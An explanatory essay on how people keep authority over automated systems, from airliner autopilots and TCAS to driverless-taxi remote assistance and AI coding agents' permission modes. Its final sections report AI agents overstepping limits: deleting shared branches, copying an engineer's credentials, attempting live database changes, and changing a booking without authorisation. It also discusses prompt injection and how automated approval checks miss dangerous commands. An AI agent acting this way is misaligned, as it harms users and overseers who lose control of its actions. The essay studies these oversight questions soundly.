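According to the FAA, investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had been taught. The Tupolev crew's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The 757's operator used clearer FAA guidance that put the TCAS advisory first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found the international rules ambiguous,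 and that regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently.

Each crew treated the choice as its own, as the word "advisory" suggests. But once the 757's crew had begun to descend, their safety depended on the Tupolev not descending too. The Tupolev's advisory was now half of a joint plan, and the 757's crew was already carrying out the other half. The Tupolev's pilots still had the authority to refuse, and even level flight would probably have saved everyone, since the 757 was some 1,100 feet below its original height when they collided. Part of that descent came from the later call to descend faster, but a few hundred feet would have been enough.

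Under international procedures, pilots must now follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when a controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre against it. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that American crews were already taught to put TCAS first. Pilots may still decline an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and a stall or terrain warning takes precedence. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over.

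TCAS can be wrong, but it ranks above the controller because it has coordinated with the other aircraft, which the controller may not have done at that moment. The BFU also argued that stopping to clarify the situation could use up the time left to avoid a collision.

Since 2009, the autopilot on the Airbus A380 has been able to fly resolution advisories itself. The crew can disconnect it and fly by hand, but if they do nothing, the aircraft follows the advisory. This helps pilots who react slowly or pull too hard. It would help less with a crew who, like the Tupolev's, have already decided that the controller is right, because they can still disconnect the autopilot.

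### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the control forces meet certification rules. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down if the angle of attack became too high. It took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

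Each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor still showed a high angle. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS bypassed that cutout because pilots would normally be pulling back when MCAS was needed.

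Pilots could turn MCAS off and keep it off with two switches on the centre console. The switches also cut off the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing expected pilots to treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for, and left MCAS out of the flight crew manual.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's final accident report (2019), a different crew had met the same fault the previous evening. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, but their written report did not mention the switches. Flight 610's crew faced a stall warning, conflicting speed readings and repeated nose-down trim. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with his trim switch,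 then handed over to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The evening flight shows that crews could survive the fault, though that crew needed several minutes and help from an extra person in the cockpit. It also weakens the claim that any trained pilot would recognize a runaway stabilizer, because MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently rather than continuously, as in a classic runaway.

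In November 2018, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the cutout procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used it on 10 March 2019, about half a minute after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. By then the trim was well nose-down, and the aircraft was flying very fast because the engines were still near takeoff thrust. Air loads at that speed make the trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

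The FAA had mentioned in its guidance that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting it off. The crew did so only partly. Ethiopia's investigators mainly blamed MCAS in their 2022 report. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report included too little about the crew's handling of thrust and trim. Both points can be true, but the role of MCAS matters more for design, because a crew who had been told of the procedure and quickly reached the right switch still needed to relieve the forces with electric trim first.

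Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were also weak. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

The redesign, which the FAA required in November 2020, compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once for each high-angle event, and its strength is limited so that pilots can still hold the nose up with the column alone. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. Comparing two sensors can't identify which one is wrong, but this isn't necessary because the aircraft remains flyable without MCAS.

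### What a usable override needs

| | Nagoya | Überlingen | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could override | Either pilot | The Tupolev's pilot in command, though documents disagreed about who that was | Either pilot |
| How | Disconnect the autopilots, then trim back | Fly the other way | Trim back, then use the cutout switches |
| What they knew | The mode, but not the stabilizer's position | The advisory, but not that the 757 was already descending on the matching one | Lion Air: nothing about MCAS. Ethiopian: the procedure |
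| Time | 31 seconds with the autopilots engaged, 56 more before impact | 36 seconds from advisory to collision | Lion Air: several minutes. Ethiopian: under four |

The Nagoya captain pointed out the active mode twice and still didn't understand why the nose was rising. Crews need to see how hard a machine is working against them as well as which mode it is in. An alarm that sounded whenever the stabilizer moved would soon annoy pilots, and Airbus removed one for that reason. An alarm that sounded only when the stabilizer kept moving against a pilot's steady push would sound less often and be more informative.

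The action people take instinctively should also work. At Nagoya the first officer pushed on the column, and in the 737s the pilots pulled, but neither action took control away from the machine. Designers can make force on the column disconnect the automation, as regulators eventually required on the A300, if they also make the disconnection impossible to miss.

A pilot who stops the machine may still be unable to control the aircraft if the machine's last action stays in place. The Nagoya and Ethiopian crews both switched off the system that had moved the stabilizer, but they couldn't overcome the stabilizer's effect. A good test is whether an average pilot could take over at any point during the machine's action and hold the aircraft by hand. The redesigned MCAS has to pass something like this test, and the original would have failed it after a few activations. The override should also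 stay in force until the pilot cancels it, without taking away the controls the pilot needs for recovery.

None of this would have prevented the collision at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew could override TCAS completely and did. When other people are relying on a machine's instruction, the crew needs to know beforehand which instruction takes priority, and anyone who departs from it needs a quick way to tell the others. A stronger override makes this problem worse because it makes it easier to depart from the instruction others are relying on.

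Finally, designers need to measure how long all this takes when crews aren't expecting the fault and other alarms are sounding. The Ethiopian crew reached the cutout switches in about half a minute. That would be a respectable time for diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, but it was several times longer than the guidance allowed.

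## Supervising many machines, and humans who only advise

The controller handling the two aircraft over Überlingen missed the 757 crew's report of their descent because he was busy with another aircraft on a second screen. A person supervising several machines has the same difficulty, since they may have final authority over all of them but can use it on only one at a time. Meanwhile, the others have to run by themselves, and any that need help have to wait.

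### How many machines one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses two times to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to an acceptable standard.

Their example is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user gives it and stops when it reaches a tree or a rock. Its neglect time depends on the terrain as well as the robot. A long neglect time isn't always a good sign. A slower robot would have a longer neglect time because it would take longer to reach the next tree, but it would also take longer to reach its target.

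In each cycle, a machine runs alone for the neglect time, NT, and then takes up the interaction time, IT. It therefore needs this share of the person's time:

*IT / (NT + IT)*

The person has no time left when the shares of all the machines add up to 1. The largest number of identical machines one person can handle, called the fan-out, is therefore

*fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*

Suppose a delivery robot runs for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of help (its interaction time). It takes up a sixth of a person's time, so one person can supervise six such robots, a fan-out of six. The person helps each robot in turn and gets back to the first after 12 minutes, just as it needs help again. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 11. The formula isn't specific to robots, so it would apply equally to someone supervising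 several AI agents.

Interaction time is mostly thinking. The person has to choose a robot, understand its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows, so the formula is too optimistic for large groups. Software can choose which robot to show next, but a poor rule wastes the person's attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security guard whose screen shows the cameras with the most movement, which in a windstorm are the ones pointed at trees.

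Nobody can directly observe when a person is thinking about a robot, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure the fan-out and use it to calculate how long the person spends on each robot. Someone who can keep five robots going, each with a neglect time of ten minutes, must be spending about two and a half minutes on each, even if their hands are on the controls for only one minute.

### Waits that nobody notices

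Six robots fit the schedule above only if they need help exactly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting. A machine may wait in a queue because the person is helping another one, or it may wait because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. With WT as the total of both, the estimate becomes

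*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

If each delivery robot spends one minute in a queue and two minutes unnoticed, the fan-out falls from six to three.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. They replanned routes when targets or threats changed, in one quiet and one busy 30-minute session. Three people worked from a table of times, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline with computer recommendations for avoiding busy periods. For the remaining three, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

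| Type of delay | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to do and instructing the drone | 81.5 seconds |
| Waiting in a queue | 35.0 seconds |
| Waiting unnoticed | 263.7 seconds |

Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was smallest for the group with the veto, so automating the firing helped but didn't remove the problem. The group with recommendations did badly in the busy session. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, failed to notice drones that needed attention, and built up long queues.

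The comparison between designs is weak evidence because each group had only three people. The formula is also rough, since it counts the time a drone waits in a queue as lost even though the person is helping another drone. This matters little here because queues made up only about 9 percent of the measured delay. Most of the delay came from people not noticing a problem, which a faster interface alone wouldn't fix.

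Experience outside the laboratory was also discouraging. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) describe a US military plan for one supervisor to do work that then required two or three people. They note that earlier attempts to give Predator drone crews more aircraft had limited success, and that control stations already had difficulty supporting a single vehicle.

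### Driverless taxis that ask for advice

Machines can report problems that their supervisors fail to notice. Driverless taxis do this, and most companies also let the vehicle decide whether to accept the person's answer.

Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes how its cars get advice from remote workers. When a car's driving system meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of workers, where it goes to someone trained for that type of question. The worker may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The driving system then uses or rejects the advice, and the worker returns to the pool. In one example, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Cars keep driving themselves while they wait for a reply, and Waymo says they resolve the vast majority of their questions before one arrives.

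Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars continuously and can't steer them. Specially trained staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The letter lists no command for stopping a moving car, although Waymo withheld the exact boundaries of the system as confidential.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one worker for every 43 vehicles, or somewhat fewer if we count only vehicles on the road and not those charging or parked. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker is on duty. These ratios don't measure how much the cars depend on people. If each answer took 20 seconds, a worker who never paused could give 180 an hour, so the true rate could be anything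 up to one answer every two miles.

The companies could settle the question by disclosing how often remote staff help, but all seven that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. That suggests its software has improved at passing obstacles, but the total number of requests could still have risen.

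Tesla's remote staff in Austin have more control than Waymo's once they are connected to a car, but they can't decide on their own to take it over. They can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and as a last resort drive it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. They can take over only when the car has stopped or almost stopped, and only if the driving system grants access. They also can't choose when to connect to a car, because Tesla's software assigns them to requests for help.

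Other companies fall between the two. May Mobility's staff approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, and the driving system then checks them again, so either side can block the manoeuvre. Motional's staff can direct a car to stop, but the driving system carries out and controls the stop.

Delay is one reason to let the vehicle refuse a remote worker's suggestion. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay between a car and its workers in the Philippines as 250 milliseconds. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about four metres before the worker can begin to react. The worker is therefore poorly placed to prevent a collision, and a suggestion that was safe when sent may not be safe when it arrives. Security is another reason. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says an intruder can't steer a truck remotely if Aurora's own staff can't. The disadvantage is that a worker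 who sees a danger the vehicle has missed may have no way to stop the vehicle.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was on the opposite side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

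The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

Markey's office asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the worker outdated images. The worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain this error. A delay is possible, but Waymo's typical one-way delay to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. The worker may have had a poor view or made a mistake. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

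The car's power to reject advice didn't help because the advice answered a factual question. A driving system can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, as in Waymo's example of the cyclist. A factual answer is much harder to check, because the car asked only after its sensors had left some doubt. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the same problem with the roles reversed, since the crew relied on the computer's classification.

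A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. A better rule would keep the car stopped after a "No" until a second worker agreed or the car's own sensors clearly showed that the signals were off.

Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo did. But unlike those drivers, Waymo's cars all run the same software, so other cars can repeat one car's mistake. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year before the company announced a recall in December. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. The January case is evidence that remote advice can cause such an error, but it doesn't show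 how many of the others had the same cause.

### Who supervises the fleet

Waymo's remote workers do almost none of the five jobs that Sheridan assigns to a supervisor. They don't choose the destination or watch the trip, and they can't step in unless the car sends a request. Aurora compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with airline dispatchers, saying that dispatchers follow a flight throughout, while Waymo's workers don't follow cars.

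The arrangement reverses level 5 of the ten-level scale, because the person recommends an action and the computer carries it out if its own checks allow. The remote worker doesn't have supervisory control over individual manoeuvres, and the arrangement doesn't meet Billings's requirement that a responsible human be able to countermand the machine easily. Tesla's arrangement comes closer while a worker is driving, but that is direct remote control at walking or jogging speed.

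A collision in Santa Monica shows how little a remote worker can do at the critical moment. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The driving system alone handled the seconds before the impact. A remote worker then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

People still hold authority over driverless taxis, but mostly over the fleet and its rules.

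| Decision | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to make a particular manoeuvre | The driving system, usually | A Waymo car waits for a cyclist before taking a suggested path |
| How many cars to run | The company | Zoox reduces the number available if its remote staff are overloaded |
| What software the cars use | The company, under regulators' oversight | Waymo recalls 3,067 vehicles for an update |
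| Whether the company may operate | State and federal regulators | California grants Nuro a deployment permit |

At this level, the company exercises supervisory control over the fleet as a whole and does all five of Sheridan's jobs. It decides where the cars operate, programs them, reviews their performance, changes the software and learns from incidents. Fan-out doesn't limit the company in the same way, because one software update, good or bad, can change thousands of cars without anyone attending to each.

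Fleet authority is also slow. The federal road-safety regulator opened its evaluation of the school-bus incidents on 17 October 2025, and Waymo notified the regulator of the recall on 10 December. The Austin car passed the bus a month later. Even an effective recall can only prevent future errors of the same kind, so it doesn't replace someone who can stop a car while it is making one.

Zoox's policy of withdrawing cars is a sensible response to the limits that Cummings and Mitchell measured, because it reduces the demand for help when staff can't keep up. Judging whether a company has enough staff would require figures on how often cars request help, how long they wait and how often the answers are wrong. Judging whether cars should have final authority would also require knowing how often they reject correct advice. No federal standard governs remote assistance, but Markey's office has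 announced legislation that would set standards for delays and staff qualifications and require companies to report on their operations.

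## AI agents and the people who approve their actions

A remote worker for a driverless taxi helps when the car sends a question. Programmers who use an AI coding agent do something similar for much of the day, because the agent works through a task on their computer and pauses for approval before running particular commands. But the programmers also chose the task, and they usually have to deal with the result.

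Companies don't agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as defining agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The AI company Anthropic's definition describes AI models as "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks", which refers to moment-to-moment control and doesn't specify who has final authority. Anthropic's Claude Code is a useful example because the company publishes data on how people use it.

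### One instruction, out and back

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a code project. Some branches exist only on the programmer's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent's AI model interprets the instruction and plans the work. It then issues tool calls, which are requests to ordinary software such as a text editor or a command line, and uses each result to choose the next call. At the end it writes a report. The programmer can interrupt at any point.

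| | Airliner on autopilot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | A descent angle set with a knob | A sentence such as "clean up old branches" |
| Plan | Control rules that engineers wrote beforehand | Steps that the model writes for this task |
| Action | Movements of the control surfaces | Tool calls |
| Feedback | Sensor readings | The output of each call |
| Report | Cockpit displays | A written summary |
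| Intervention | A new entry, or the disconnect button | A new instruction, or an interruption |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a programmer asked an agent to clean up branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the local branches.

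The mistake resembles the misread descent entry at Strasbourg, except that an ordinary sentence isn't limited to two possible meanings as that entry was, and no indicator shows which meaning the model is using. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

Engineers test an autopilot's control rules before an airline uses them, but an AI agent writes its plan when it gets the task. An agent with a command line can do almost anything the user's account allows, including steps that neither the user nor the designers listed. Inagaki's argument from prior approval works best when the operator knows what the machine will do, so it is weaker for a programmer who approves a goal and may learn of the agent's actions only afterwards.

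Even strangers can direct an agent. It reads web pages and files in the same language as its instructions, so an attacker can plant false instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection.

Unlike the computers of the 1970s, though, an agent can ask what the supervisor meant, as Sheridan's office staff could. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped work, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, clarifying a vague request in 13 percent, and asking for approval in 11 percent. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

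The median stretch of work by an agent lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Users don't always know when they are needed while an agent is working. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

### Ways of giving permission

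According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code still showed a permission prompt by default before every command and file change when Anthropic introduced automatic approval. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale, because the agent carries out each action only if the person approves it.

Constant prompts are tiresome, so users can also write rules that approve a class of commands in advance. A narrow rule might allow only a program that formats code. Many rules are much broader. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5 percent allowed every command and another 43 percent allowed a general-purpose programming language, which is much the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched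 off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval with exceptions the default for new sessions on most of its subscriptions. Routine actions go ahead, while an AI model checks the riskier ones and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it must go back to asking for approval, and if nobody is there to answer, the software ends the session.

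The last option is to review finished work. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before anyone merges them into the main code.

| Form of permission | What the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Whether this command may run | The agent waits |
| Rules set in advance | Which classes of command may run | Matching commands run, and the agent asks about the rest |
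| Automatic approval with exceptions | What to do when the check keeps blocking the agent | The agent continues unless the check stops it |
| Review afterwards | Whether to accept the finished work | The work stays out of the main code |

A single session can combine all of these. An edit may be at level 7 or above when the agent makes it, and at level 5 while it waits to be merged into the main code. The agent's level therefore depends on which action is being considered.

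### Do people read the prompts?

According to Anthropic's August figures, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The rate alone is little evidence of whether they read the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Testing this required showing users a command they should refuse.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The result fits older experiments on complacency, in which people missed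 faults in automation that had seemed steady.

Requiring approval from both a person and the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused six of those. If people's errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16.

The testers in the study had none of their own work at risk, and a programmer protecting a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic commissioned the study and benefits commercially if its agent interrupts people less. The catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. For an earlier version, Anthropic reported false alarms on 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff.

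That version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The sample is small, but real cases are probably a harder test than planted ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. The company concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, the check is "arguably a regression".

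Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that endless prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points out that the check still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would reduce how much depends on anyone's approval.

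### Which questions are worth asking

Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans an agent shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect taste or a change of mind rather than a danger they spotted. Still, they show that people use their authority when they have something to judge. Approving a plan can't replace every later check, because the plan doesn't list each command.

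*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a human took part in the same tasks. In one, an agent had to move a customer to the cheapest economy flights the next day. Working alone, it kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without authorisation. Working as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, confirmed its choice and got the booking right. When the human led throughout, the result was also right but took about 50 percent more exchanges. Across the benchmark, equal partnership in the best case led to success on 65.4 percent of the tasks that agents had failed alone, while further human control brought diminishing and sometimes negative returns. Participants who follow a benchmark's settings may not get bored as real supervisors do.

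As users gain experience, they move away from approving every step. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

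That is plausible, but the figures can't establish it, because experienced users may attempt harder tasks and people who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up. Users also interrupted for different reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help. These figures don't measure how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

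### Why reversibility matters more than the number of approvals

Approval is only one way to limit the damage from a wrong action:

*expected loss = chance the action is wrong × chance nobody stops it × loss that remains after undoing it*

A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands reduces the expected damage by about a seventh, while a backup that recovers 99 percent of the damage reduces it a hundredfold. Adding approvals to reversible actions therefore achieves little, and may increase the damage if it tires the reviewer before an irreversible one.

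Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions taken through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions an agent takes can't be undone. If the agent asks for approval of all 1,000, most of those eight will come after the fiftieth prompt, when the testers were refusing about 5 percent of dangerous commands. If it asks only about the eight, the reviewer should still refuse dangerous commands at the testers' early rate of about 17 percent. The comparison is rough because the testers' figures come from a different setting, and 17 percent is still poor, but it is about three times the detection rate with less than a hundredth of the prompts.

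Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and how difficult or expensive it is to reverse, not on who authorised it. An irreversible payment, for example, is no easier to recover because a person signed off on it. They suggest having the agent write a draft or a pending record that a person then commits. This lets the agent work quickly on the draft while the person approves the one step that is hard to reverse.

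An agent can pause for human approval through a checkpoint or through escalation. At a checkpoint, the agent pauses at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. In escalation, it pauses when it judges that it shouldn't go on alone. Escalation takes less of the supervisor's attention, but it works only if the agent recognises its own limits, so fixed checkpoints are safer for irreversible steps that designers can identify in advance.

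People can't identify every irreversible action an AI agent might take. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may leak it permanently. Actions can also become irreversible later. A programmer can easily undo a code change the same day, but not so easily once other people have built on it or a company has used it to train a model.

### Roles for the user, and limits for the agent

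In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy for agents by the user's role. They argue that an agent's autonomy is a decision for the designer, separate from its capabilities. As an example, they show how an agent with a fixed set of tools could research the economic impact of generative AI at different levels.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) wrote *Separating Capability from Permission* for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they all work. They grade an agent once for what it can do and once for what the organisation allows it to do. The permission grade cannot exceed the capability grade. Reviewers start at that limit and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

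| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request | "Hands on": the agent does one bounded task when called |
| 2 | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over | "Instructions on": the agent advises and the person acts |
| 3 | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for direction | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
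| 4 | Approver: the agent pauses before consequential actions | "Mind on": the person sets goals and limits but doesn't approve steps |
| 5 | Observer: the agent runs by itself and the user monitors | "Mind off": the person sets policy and the agent decides within it |

The schemes number their levels differently. An agent that pauses for approval before each consequential action is at level 4 in the first scheme and level 3 in the second, and for those actions it would be at level 5 on the original ten-level scale. A contract or regulation that mentioned "a level 4 agent" without naming the scheme could permit irreversible actions that nobody had approved.

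Feng and colleagues had already separated capability from authority, so Zheng and colleagues are a little unfair in claiming that existing schemes often confuse the two. Zheng and colleagues do add a decision procedure that accounts for reversibility. At the third level, for instance, a coding agent's saved changes count as reversible, but a command to an industrial chemical process does not. Even a very capable agent in the chemical plant would therefore need approval or some other safeguard for each such command.

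Neither scheme specifies who has final authority. At Feng and colleagues' third level, the user can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over the work. They also define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. An agent could therefore be at the lowest level of autonomy, with an "operator" in charge throughout, even though no person is involved.

AI agents can be allowed to do much less than they are capable of. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised people, six investigated faults without changing anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison in live service. The survey covers systems described in research papers, so companies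 may be granting more authority in private. Programmers grant agents authority more freely, perhaps because they can test code and usually restore the old version.

### More changes for each reviewer

The reviewer's time limits how much finished work can be reviewed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double the rate at which each engineer completed pull requests within twelve months, with the help of AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools.

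The company approached its target in the tenth month. By the end, it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and automated review covered more changes than human review. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Engineers didn't cancel or repair merged changes more often than before, so the quality measures did not get worse. Human review may have been catching few important problems, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well enough. But these measures count only the problems that somebody noticed, and people who review less may notice less. A reviewer could also approve good code without comment after reading it carefully. The study shows that human attention per change fell, but it doesn't establish how much safety the company lost.

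The evidence also comes from one company, whose developers had unlimited access to the tools and chose when to start using them. Open-source projects, where anyone can offer changes, show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review, though some of these may have closed because the project rejected them. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got less scrutiny than core members, although one would expect them to get more.

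Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the danger is greatest in companies that use AI to build more AI. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They also quote an Anthropic employee who said of days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

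They propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development that depended on it would stop until they could. They also call approval without comprehension meaningless, which is too strong, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the code can still reject it for failing a test. But tests catch only what somebody thought to test, so the audits could be valuable for important components, though nobody has yet shown that they work.

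The number of agents makes this harder. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of adoption at which hundreds or thousands of agents run while a person steers "by intent" and deals with exceptions. Under the fan-out formula, one person could supervise that many agents only if each needed almost no attention, or if other machines did most of the supervising.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

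All these arrangements depend on the agent being subordinate, meaning that it stays within its authority and accepts a refusal. An autopilot is subordinate mostly because of its wiring, since pressing the disconnect button cuts it off. Whether an agent is subordinate also depends on how the model behaves, which developers can measure but can't guarantee.

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents overstepped. Agents have deleted shared branches, copied an engineer's access credentials to another system, and attempted changes to a live database. The company attributes these actions to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help and took initiative the user hadn't intended. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

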